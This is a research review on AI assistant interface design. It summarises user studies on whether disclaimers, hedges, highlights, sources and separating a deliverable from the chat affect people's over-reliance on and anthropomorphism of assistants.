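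- In an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed a reasoning question with an AI that argued for the wrong answer, or saw a one-line hint giving that answer. Each student had already answered the question correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. The conversation changed 42 percent of answers and the hint 17 percent. This measured over-reliance and not just belief, but the conversation contained arguments and the hint had none.
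- *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) reports that participants often put conditions on relying on a chatbot, because its answers were easy to get but harder to inspect. Some asked the same question again to see whether the answer changed. The study recorded what people said they would rely on, which may differ from what they do at work.
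- Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, had 16 people look up health questions using a text chat, a smart speaker and a small robot. They trusted information from the text chat more than information from the robot. All three interfaces were conversational, so the study had no document to compare them with.

Huschens and colleagues got ratings near the top of their scale, which left little room for any layout to raise them. The health texts got ratings near the middle, so layout could have raised or lowered them.

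The scales have another weakness for this question, because people rated whole texts without being asked to identify the mistake. A reader who gave a faulty answer a low score may have spotted the error or only sensed that something was off. The analyst with the canned-coffee summary needs to know that the 8 percent is the weak point, and she could be suspicious of the whole page without knowing which number to check.

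### Noticing what is missing

Conversation may have an advantage when information is missing. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked people to imagine choosing a restaurant whose hygiene grade was unavailable. Some saw a listing from the review site Yelp with a dash or "Not Reported by Owner" in place of the grade. Others heard a recorded phone call in which a customer asked for the grade and the restaurant declined to give it, for example by saying "I'm not prepared to share that information".

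People who heard the call were less willing to eat there and more likely to remember that the grade was missing. A pause before the refusal made them even warier. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with Google Assistant, whether people heard the exchange or read it as a chat.

The comparisons were not perfectly matched. The written chat worded the refusal differently from the Yelp page. A third experiment, about hiring a dog walker, used identical wording, but one group heard it and the other read it. The effect still appeared in all three experiments, which had more than 3,500 participants in total.

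This can be reconciled with the findings on false claims. In ordinary conversation, people assume that the other person is telling the truth, which would make a false statement more believable in a chat. They also wonder about the motive when that person won't answer a question, which would make a refusal more suspicious.

The advantage applies only when the conversation mentions the gap, so it would not help the analyst notice a competitor that the canned-coffee summary left out without mention. Her assistant's remark that it could not find the survey behind the 8 percent is closer to the restaurant's refusal. She may be more likely to notice and remember it as a sentence in the chat than as a dash in a table, which is a reason to keep such a caveat in the conversation even when it also appears in the document.

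In the first restaurant experiment, some participants got both the phone call and the Yelp page, the closest that any condition in these studies came to a divided screen. They were less put off by the missing grade than people who got only the call. Gurney and colleagues had expected the combination to work about as well as the call alone. Adding a tidy document beside a conversation may draw attention away from a warning in the conversation, although this call was with a person, not an AI, and the page contained some details that the call left out.

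### No direct test of a divided reply

Searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, found no experiment that showed people the same reply as a single stream and with the deliverable set apart from the conversation. The searches could have missed a study in a psychology or medical journal.

Some experiments with new interfaces come close to testing this. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) compared interactive interfaces built by a model with ordinary chat. About a quarter of Claude's replies in the chat condition came with an artifact, but the researchers kept only the text to make the comparison fair. This removed the arrangement that a test of separation would need. *PromptCanvas* (2025) compared a writing workspace with a ChatGPT-style chat running on the same model. The workspace also gave people adjustable controls, so any difference in results could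 have come from those.

The existing experiments apply most directly to readers like the analyst's director, who sees only the summary. His position is roughly that of the participants who read the article or the encyclopedia page. If the results carry over, he may be slightly better than the analyst at doubting a false figure. He may also be influenced by the document's apparent source. The participants who read an article had no reason to think a chatbot wrote it, and he may not know that one wrote the summary.

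In the experiments, people who read a document had no conversation around it. The analyst, however, asks for the summary, reads the greeting and perhaps watches the text appear before she looks at the page in its own panel. If a conversation anywhere on the screen is enough to make her more trusting, a border around the summary will do little to help her judge it. Moving the summary into its own panel could help if her trust depends on whether a claim looks like something the assistant is telling her. The studies so far are compatible with either possibility, because each changed the whole screen at once.

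## Do visible marks and notes beside an output reduce over-reliance?

Some marks and notes reduce over-reliance. In several experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the screen marked a particular doubtful claim or gave them a way to check it. General warnings have worked less reliably, and explanations written by the model can make people more likely to accept its mistakes. Most of these experiments compared a note with no note, not the same note in the chat, the margin and the document, so they provide better evidence about what a caveat should contain than about where it should go.

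### General disclaimers

In January 2026, ChatGPT still showed "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Greussing and colleagues had tested a similar warning in the first of their two studies. They showed 508 people in Germany a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and one group also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor quality.

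The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitude toward chatbots mattered far more. Some people probably missed the warning, since 55 percent failed a question about whether the study had told them anything about the data sources. But the results stayed much the same when the team excluded those who failed.

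As in their second study, though, everything in the chat was accurate, so the experiment did not test whether a disclaimer helps people resist false claims.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) included false claims. The researchers recruited 400 Americans for two difficult tasks: logic questions from the US law school admission test, and guessing the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design, and then answered again. The advice came in four versions. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

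| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer hinted at but not stated | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder version significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance. With highlighting, people rejected wrong advice more often but also seemed to follow right advice less often, although the second change was not statistically significant. No version improved the balance on the jar task, and no version significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

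That is modest support for a sentence that takes almost no effort to add. Each participant also saw advice only four times. A regular chatbot user might see the same reminder thousands of times, and the researchers warned that people could learn to ignore it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises a similar concern about standard disclaimers, which appear under many different kinds of AI response. A disclaimer that appears under both a recipe and a drug dose doesn't help the reader decide which to check.

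*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it, but false claims from an AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. Similarly, the analyst with the canned-coffee summary may agree that chatbots make mistakes and still forward the 8 percent figure, since the disclaimer applies equally to every sentence on the page.

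### Explanations and sources

Assistants often explain why an answer is right, which might help people catch mistakes. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, after seeing an answer to each from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

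| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When a wrong answer had both an explanation and sources, people agreed with it almost as much as when it had neither.

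Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one in every task that offered them. When Theta was wrong and supplied sources, people who clicked got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not. Those who clicked may simply have been more careful. Several participants described the mere presence of links as reassuring, which is a risk when the links are bad. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, but chatbots have been known to cite sources that do not exist.

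People also agreed less often with wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves (70 percent) than with other wrong answers (83 percent). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. The contradictions arose by chance, and those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions so that more readers notice them.

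*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar difference between explanations and evidence. Participants checked AI answers against a document using retrieved passages, an AI explanation or only the full PDF. The passages and the explanation both made checking faster, but people who got the explanation relied more on the answers and missed more of the wrong ones. For complicated questions, the full PDF may have led to more accurate judgments than either one.

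For the market summary, then, a link to the trade magazine article is probably more useful than a paragraph in the chat about why 8 percent is plausible.

### Coloring the doubtful words

A colored mark can direct attention to one number without adding text. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs by comparing their cargo space with their length. In the first experiment, an AI search tool tended to give a wrong figure in the last task. On that task, 47 percent of its users chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of ordinary search engine users, yet the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

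In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI search tool, and only the color of the numbers varied. One group saw plain text, another saw red highlighting on any number to which the model assigned a probability of 50 percent or less, and a third also saw green highlighting on the more probable numbers. On the misleading task, 26 percent of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 58 percent of those who saw both colors. Accuracy on the routine tasks was high in all three groups.

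The marks worked largely by prompting people to search again. Most participants without them decided after one search, while most participants with them ran two or more. The setup also favored the marks, because the researchers had arranged for the model's errors to come with low confidence. A model can also give a wrong number with high confidence, and that number would not be marked red.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a way to score the uncertainty of individual passages, acknowledges this problem. One common method checks whether a model keeps giving the same answer, so a false claim that the model repeats every time gets the lowest uncertainty score. The paper also warns that people who see a few highlighted passages may assume the rest have been checked. If a red mark on the 8 percent leads the analyst to trust the sentence about Germany and Poland, she may be no better off.

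Programmers have the same problem with AI-written code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers at a technology company complete three short Python tasks with AI suggestions. One suggestion had no highlights, one highlighted tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model had given a low probability, and one highlighted tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would change.

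Highlighting improbable tokens did not help. Tasks took an average of 9.6 minutes with those highlights and 9.3 minutes with none. They took 8.6 minutes with likely edits highlighted, which was significantly faster than with improbable tokens highlighted but only marginally faster than with no highlights. A 10-minute limit cut off many attempts, which makes the times harder to interpret. Still, the difference between the two kinds of highlight makes sense, because an improbable token may not need editing. For example, a model may be unsure whether to call a variable "count" or "total" when either would work.

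Programmers passed 50 percent of the tests when likely edits were highlighted, 38 percent with no highlights and 30 percent when improbable tokens were highlighted, but these differences were not statistically significant. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's Microsoft review of about 50 papers, says that highlighting likely edits led to code that performed better on tests, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

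A larger experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), had more discouraging results. Marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. Marks that showed uncertainty about relations in the answer, instead of single words, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They apparently treated the marks as a substitute for checking, the opposite of what happened in the SUV experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the SUV marks appeared on a few numbers that people needed for their decision and could easily look up again.

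Highlighting can also point to useful evidence. In *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to reply to customer questions about iPhones using a reference document. Each person worked without AI, with a GPT-4 chat, with the chat plus suggested messages to send it, and with the chat plus highlighting, which listed key sentences from the document. Another 106 people then judged pairs of replies, including some that GPT-4 had written alone.

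Replies written with highlighted sentences averaged 1,467 on a scale where the average reply scored 1,500. The averages were 1,486 for plain conversation, 1,501 for people without AI and 1,525 for suggested messages, but none of these differences was significant. GPT-4 alone averaged 1,592. Song and colleagues stress that the best seven replies from the plain-conversation and suggested-message conditions beat GPT-4's seven. This comparison favors the people because it takes the best seven of their 31 replies and all of GPT-4's. The judges rated the quality of the finished replies, and the experiment did not measure how many AI errors the writers had caught.

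### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also express doubt in words. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models’ Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw AI answers, half of them wrong. In one of those groups, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with a neutral hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

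| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with neutral hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording differed significantly from answers without hedges. This does not show that the word "I" made the difference, because the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Within the neutral group, people agreed with 85 percent of the plain answers and 71 percent of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group. Neutral wording may therefore work about as well as first-person wording on the particular answer it accompanies.

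When a reply is divided between a chat and a summary, "I'm not sure" works in the chat but not in the summary, where "I" would refer to the analyst. Neutral wording, such as "the survey behind this figure is unavailable", can go in either place.

The researchers hedged answers at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. People's accuracy rose because the AI was wrong half the time, which gave them more reason to check its answers. With a more accurate assistant, random hedges could lead people to reject correct answers.

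People may not read mild hedges as doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 68 percent of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". If the assistant couldn't find a survey, for example, it should say so instead of rating its own confidence.

### Critiques and InkSync's warnings

*It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", short critiques placed next to an AI's suggestions, on 24 spreadsheet users. Participants used an AI tool to make a shortlist, either of charities applying for grants or of bad films for a family movie night. The tool displayed each proposed criterion on a card, and for half of the participants the card included a provocation about that criterion.

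The researchers concluded from interviews and from what people said as they worked that provocations encouraged critical thinking. But they found no significant difference between the groups in the variety of the shortlists, how often people reflected aloud, or overall scores for reflection and trust. People who saw provocations were also less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong, with an average of 3.1 out of 5 against 4.1 for the others. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that people relied too much on the critiques themselves. With 12 people in each group and many questions, the difference could also be due to chance. The tasks had no correct shortlist, so the researchers could not count how many mistakes people accepted.

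Critiques of specific errors look more promising. In their review, Passi and colleagues report that people found 50 percent more mistakes in AI-written summaries when they also saw the AI's critiques of those summaries. In another experiment they cover, having the AI argue both for and against a claim improved people's accuracy by about 20 percent in cases where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong. Unlike the explanations that increased agreement with Theta, these notes gave people a reason to doubt the output. Passi and colleagues caution that people also find such notes convincing when the notes contain contradictions or fabrications.

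InkSync, the editor described in *Beyond the Chat*, uses a simpler signal based on whether a suggested edit adds information that was not in the document. The AI labels each edit when it suggests it. If the edit adds information, the menu for accepting or dismissing it warns that the information is new and unverified, and a "Verify" button offers web searches for checking it. The model only has to detect whether a claim is new, not whether it is false, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 195 of the 200 edits they checked.

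The researchers tested this with 35 people who were customizing emails for a fictional travel agency. They secretly instructed GPT-4 to put subtle errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants kept 23 percent of the inaccurate edits out of their emails without the warning and the button, and 44 percent with both, so they still accepted more than half of the errors. The order of the tasks in the paper suggests that everyone did the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

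A separate check at the end caught more errors. In a third task, participants reviewed an email that someone had already edited, with all the AI-written text highlighted and the new information in yellow. When the original writer had received warnings and another person then reviewed the email, they prevented or detected 73 percent of the errors, more than three times the rate with neither warnings nor a review. Since the director reads only the finished summary, a similar view of the canned-coffee page could show him which claims came from the assistant and which of those the analyst had checked.

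The experiment tested the warning and the search button together, so it can't isolate the effect of the warning's position. But both appeared where the person was about to accept the edit, and checking was quick enough that many people did it.

### The costs of marks and notes

Checking takes time. InkSync's users averaged 44 seconds on each verification. In the experiment with Theta, people took 1.39 minutes over a wrong answer with sources and 0.89 minutes over one with neither sources nor an explanation. But extra time doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting and hinted answers slowed people down far more than the reminder to verify did, but only the reminder improved the balance of reliance on the logic questions.

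Marks can also put people off a system whose answers are mostly right. In the same study, participants who saw the advice with highlighting rated it as less accurate and less helpful than participants who saw it without. First-person hedges in the medical experiment lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while neutral hedges had no such effect. A company that measures success by user satisfaction may therefore have a reason to remove a warning even if it reduces over-reliance.

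People resist stronger measures more. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a Harvard experiment in which about 200 people faced obstructions such as a timer that stopped them from answering too quickly. They handled deliberately wrong AI suggestions better than people who only got explanations, but they disliked the obstructions. A hospital might accept that trade-off more readily than someone writing an email.

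People who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud, may miss some of these marks. Red highlighting doesn't help them unless the page also labels the passage in text. A margin note can be just as hard to use if the software reads it long after the sentence it concerns. Hearing a label on every uncertain word would be tiresome. Searches found no experiments that tested these marks with screen-reader users, so the gains from color may not carry over to them.

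### Where the caveat about the 8 percent should go

The caveat about the missing survey has different advantages in each place:

| Place | What it might say | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | "I could not find the survey behind the 8 percent." | The analyst reads it as a direct admission | The number is elsewhere, and the director never sees the chat |
| Margin | "New figure, survey not found", with a link to the article | It sits beside the claim and offers a way to check it | The analyst may hide it, and some exports drop it |
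| Deliverable | "Retail sales rose 8 percent, according to a trade magazine that cites an unavailable survey." | Anyone who reads the figure also reads the caveat | It lengthens the page, and the analyst may delete it |

The main evidence for putting warnings in the chat comes from the restaurant experiments by Gurney and colleagues, where people noticed a missing hygiene grade more readily when someone declined to give it in conversation. The InkSync study is the best evidence for putting warnings in the margin, although it did not test the same warning in the chat panel.

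There is less direct evidence for the deliverable, but people's habits suggest the same conclusion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of 77 people working with a model that supplied plausible false information. Those who relied on it most often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial step of understanding the task. If such a user copied the summary, a caveat in the same sentence as the figure would be copied too.

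If the director may act on a figure, its caveat should be in the deliverable, in neutral words. The link and the button are better placed in the margin, because they help the analyst before she sends the page and would clutter it afterward. The chat can repeat the caveat in a sentence and offer to look for a better source. This repetition is worthwhile for the growth figure, but if the assistant attached a caveat to every number on the page, she would soon skip the caveats as readily as she skips the line about ChatGPT making mistakes.

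## Does separation make people treat the assistant less like a person?

Separation probably doesn't make people treat the assistant much less like a person, although the evidence is indirect. Moving a document into its own panel leaves the greetings, apologies and questions in the chat, where the user still reads them. Researchers have tested changes to an assistant's wording, voice, name and manner, but they have not tested changing only where the deliverable appears. Their results suggest that an assistant can seem more human without users trusting it more.

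### Where the cues occur

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 people in the United States to highlight whatever seemed human in replies from language models, then rewrite the replies to seem less human. At least one participant found something humanlike in about 80 percent of the replies. From these edits and earlier research, the team listed 28 kinds of change, from deleting "I" to correcting grammar.

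Many of the edits removed conversational framing, including apologies, thanks, sympathy, compliments to the user and questions such as "What do you think?" Some of these phrases reminded participants of customer service scripts, and one person said they made the AI seem "eager to please".

Phrases that make an assistant seem human are common. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, in simulated conversations, used more relationship-building language than language suggesting inner states, personhood or a body. GPT-4o used the word "I" so often that the researchers counted it separately.

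Other cues come from the interface. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) audited six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika, and noted personal names, short biographies and text that appears as if someone were typing it. They argue that the typing effect makes users think the machine is deliberating, when the full reply is usually ready almost at once. That seems overstated, because language models produce text piece by piece, so the gradual display partly reflects how the text is generated. The audit did not measure how users reacted to these features.

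| Where the cue occurs | Examples | What happens when the deliverable moves to a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "I", apologies, praise, sympathy, "happy to help", offers, questions about the user | The cues stay in the chat |
| Interface | Chat bubbles, turn-taking, a name or avatar, typing animation, a spoken voice | The document loses its bubble, but the chat keeps its name and turn-taking |
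| Deliverable | "I" and "we", advice, opinions, expressions of doubt, mistakes | The cues move with the text |

The cues in the deliverable are easy to overlook. These examples from the rewriting study could all appear in a report. Participants changed "we" to "people" because "we" implied that the system counted itself among humans. They also removed advice and value judgments. One person thought that a description of people's spiritual experiences implied that the system understood spirituality.

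In a deliverable, though, the voice may belong to someone else. If the canned-coffee summary recommends that "we should watch Poland", the analyst will probably take "we" to mean her company. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer participants flagged a humanlike persona when the user had clearly asked for role-play. People seem able to discount a voice they know someone requested, even without a visible boundary. A boundary might help more when the request leaves it unclear who is supposed to be speaking.

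Removing a humanlike cue doesn't guarantee that people will stop seeing the assistant as humanlike. For this reason, *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes humanlike design from anthropomorphism. People see happy and sad faces in car headlights, for example, even when no designer intended a face.

### The word "I" and the sound of a voice

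In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated assistant 20 set questions on subjects such as medication, careers and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the rest of the answer was the same in both versions. About half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the reply.

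The pronoun made no detectable difference to how human the system seemed, as measured by a questionnaire with a maximum score of 25. The voice raised the score by less than one point. People who heard the voice also rated the answers as more accurate, although the words were the same.

The pronoun did matter for some subjects. When the assistant used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the assistant sound like an expert on medication but like someone with an opinion on careers.

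They also suggest that people may have ignored an introduction that every reply repeated, whereas the voice continued through the whole answer. If so, moving the introduction into a separate chat panel would change little, and the cues that matter would be those that accompany the answer itself. The comparison can't establish this, because a voice and a pronoun differ in much more than how long they last.

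Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, reported the same pattern among 1,530 American adults. The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, but the system's use of "I" had no general effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system least human and trusted it least, but the researchers did not find that the cues affected some generations more than others.

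But having an assistant say "I" once before giving a drug dose is a small change compared with having it sympathize, joke and ask follow-up questions.

### A warmer chatbot in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger set of cues on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The first had a human name, a human emoji, casual wording and a varying reply speed. The second was warm and empathetic, asked social questions and adapted to the user's style. The third combined the features of the first two, and the fourth was plain and factual, with a robot emoji.

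On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, the combined version scored 0.39 points higher than the plain one. The name, emoji and casual style alone raised the rating by 0.20, and the warm manner alone by 0.18. These two effects add up to roughly the combined effect, so removing one set of cues would leave about half of the difference. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the interface from that of the framing, because the version with the name and emoji also used more casual wording.

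The team then measured trust with a game in which participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect), and further tests indicated that any real difference was smaller than 0.2. But they sent more messages to the combined version (d = 0.25).

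One possible reason is that the humanlike cues did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people still judged whether it could help them, regardless of how human it seemed.

According to the paper's abstract, humanlike design increased anthropomorphism in every country, but the results by country are less consistent. The combined version seemed significantly more human than the plain one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians also reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a name and casual style but without the warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

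The game is also a limited test of over-trust, because entrusting points to a chatbot after a chat about food is quite different from believing a false growth figure. In addition, the chats produced no document that a designer could have moved out of the conversation.

An earlier stage of the project helps explain why a side panel might not make an assistant seem much less humanlike. The team had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, but 68 percent still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. Asked what had made it feel human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 percent its grasp of their perspective and 23 percent its response speed. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, although 75 percent had rated the chatbot as conscious when a question used the word. A side panel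 wouldn't interrupt the flow of the conversation or make the assistant worse at understanding what the user wants.

### Seeming human and seeming competent

Two other studies suggest that people trust an assistant partly for reasons unrelated to how human it seems. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with more emotions were, if anything, slightly less likely to.

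*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the user's state of mind) predicted both anthropomorphism and trust, while competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism.

These are associations, so they don't show that changing one impression would change the other. A polished summary in its own panel mostly displays competence, so it could make the analyst trust the 8 percent figure more even if the assistant seemed no more human to her. A designer who wanted to reduce over-trust would therefore need to measure it directly, rather than assume that making the assistant less humanlike had reduced it.

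### The case for replacing the chat

Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that the chat format itself is the problem. Chat interfaces look like the apps people use to text their friends. The user and the system take turns, blinking dots suggest reflection, and streaming text suggests speech. When the researchers opened ChatGPT in January 2026, it showed the greeting "Where should we begin?" Claude's warning that it is an AI and can make mistakes was in the smallest type on the screen.

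They object that designers who only reword the replies leave this comparison with a person in place. They think a good interface metaphor should show both how a language model resembles a person and how it differs from one. It should also help users understand what the system is doing, such as generating text, revising it or working through a problem.

One of their examples is Be the Beat, a boombox with an AI music generator that produces music to suit the user's dancing. The user interacts with an object rather than a conversation partner. Another is a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that the system imitates language. They also designed animations to replace the usual dots before a reply and show part of the process behind it.

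A more ordinary alternative for the canned-coffee summary would be a word processor with a "Draft summary" command and a list of proposed changes to accept or reject. It would need no greeting or name. This design goes further than separation because it removes the conversation. By the same reasoning, Claude's artifact window goes only partway, since the chat is still open beside it.

Some evidence supports the broader argument. In Anderl and colleagues' study, a static page with no chat around it gave people much less sense of an intelligent being than a typing chatbot did. But *Beyond Anthropomorphism* is a design proposal and does not test its new metaphors on users. It accepts that some of them would make an assistant harder to use, and considers a little friction worthwhile if it makes people think. It also does not aim to remove every human cue, and its proposals extend to interfaces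 that exaggerate the resemblance to a person until it becomes uncomfortable.

The drawback is more obvious in everyday use. If the analyst wants to know where the 8 percent came from, typing the question is easier than finding the right command. If an interface removed the chat without offering another way to ask, she might not ask at all.

### The assistant as a colleague

Separation could even make the assistant seem more human, because people who work together often discuss a document in one place and edit it in another. If the analyst comments "this part drags" on a ChatGPT Page and the right paragraph gets shorter, the assistant will seem to have understood her. Understanding was among the qualities people mentioned most often when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what made a chatbot seem human. Nobody in these studies measured whether a work panel has this effect, but it is at least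 as plausible as the opposite.

A humanlike manner also has benefits that users would miss. In the ten-country study, 76 percent said they would prefer an AI system that was more humanlike than the one they had just used. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans and found that daily users of ChatGPT trusted it more and found it more human than people who mainly used Google did. The daily users also tended to agree that they would prefer ChatGPT for being humanlike "despite incorrect or misleading information", averaging 3.5 out of 5, against 2.7 for the Google users. The survey can't show whether the manner caused the trust, but it suggests that some people knowingly accept errors for a conversation they enjoy.

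By contrast, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found that people tended to prefer replies that sounded less human, across more than 400,000 examples of preferences and everyday use. They used a small language model to score how human a text sounded, by comparing how likely it was to follow "he said" or "she said" with how likely it was to follow "it said". In a smaller user study, people complained that phrases like "happy to help" made replies longer and less informative.

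The score covers only the first 300 characters of a reply, so a greeting at the start can strongly affect it. The preferred replies may also have been better in other ways. Still, the researchers used the score to train a model to sound less human without reducing its performance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. People say they like a human manner when surveys ask about assistants in general, but they tend to choose the answer with less chatter when comparing two responses to the same request. The analyst may enjoy a friendly discussion of her summary and still find "Happy to help with this" unnecessary when she is waiting for the summary itself. A friendly chat beside a plain document could satisfy both preferences. That is a good reason to separate the two, but the assistant would still have its personality in the chat.

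### Measures that researchers have tested

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review proposals for reducing anthropomorphism and acknowledge that few studies directly vary how human a system appears. Cheng and colleagues found a similar lack of testing for changes in wording. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' own study suggested edits, but the team did not test whether other readers found the edited replies less human.

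Some experiments in the review changed several cues at once. In one, a chatbot with informal language, a human name and conversational phrases seemed more human than a machine-like version, but it's unclear from the design which cue was responsible. In another, expressions of emotional empathy made an openly artificial chatbot seem more human, but not a chatbot with a human name. A cue's effect may therefore depend on what else is on the screen, so it is risky to predict the effect of a divided layout from studies of single phrases.

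The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed three ways to break the illusion of a companion: a short introduction before people start using the system, regular prompts to change its personality, and moments when the chatbot drops its role to remind them what it is. There is some evidence against the second idea. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders for eight personality traits and reported that participants saw the agent as more human and trusted it more. The study varied the task, not whether people had sliders, so it can't isolate the sliders' effect, but it gives no sign that being able to adjust an agent's personality makes it seem artificial.

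| Measure | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "I" with "the system" in the introduction | Framing | No overall effect among 2,165 people |
| Remove emotional empathy | Framing | An openly artificial chatbot seemed less human without it |
| Remove the name, human emoji, casual style and warmth together | Framing and interface | The chatbot seemed less human overall, but people entrusted as many points to it |
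| Let users adjust the personality | Interface | Users reported more anthropomorphism, without a comparison group that had no sliders |
| Teach people to program a voice assistant | The user's knowledge | Students felt closer to Alexa afterward and found it about as human as before |
| Remind users during the chat that they are talking to an AI | Framing | A proposal in the review, with no trial of its effect on anthropomorphism |
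| Replace the chat with another metaphor | Interface | A design proposal |
| Move the deliverable to a panel | Interface | No direct test |

Freire and colleagues recommend judging such measures by whether they prevent particular harms, and not only by how human the system seems. A measure can make the system seem less human without preventing those harms.

### What a panel could change, and what needs new wording

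If the canned-coffee summary moves to a panel and nothing else changes, the analyst may see it as a product, because it no longer appears in a speech bubble under a name, as a turn in the conversation. The analyst may still see the assistant as the summary's author. A questionnaire about "the system" could miss this difference, so researchers would need to ask about the document and the assistant separately.

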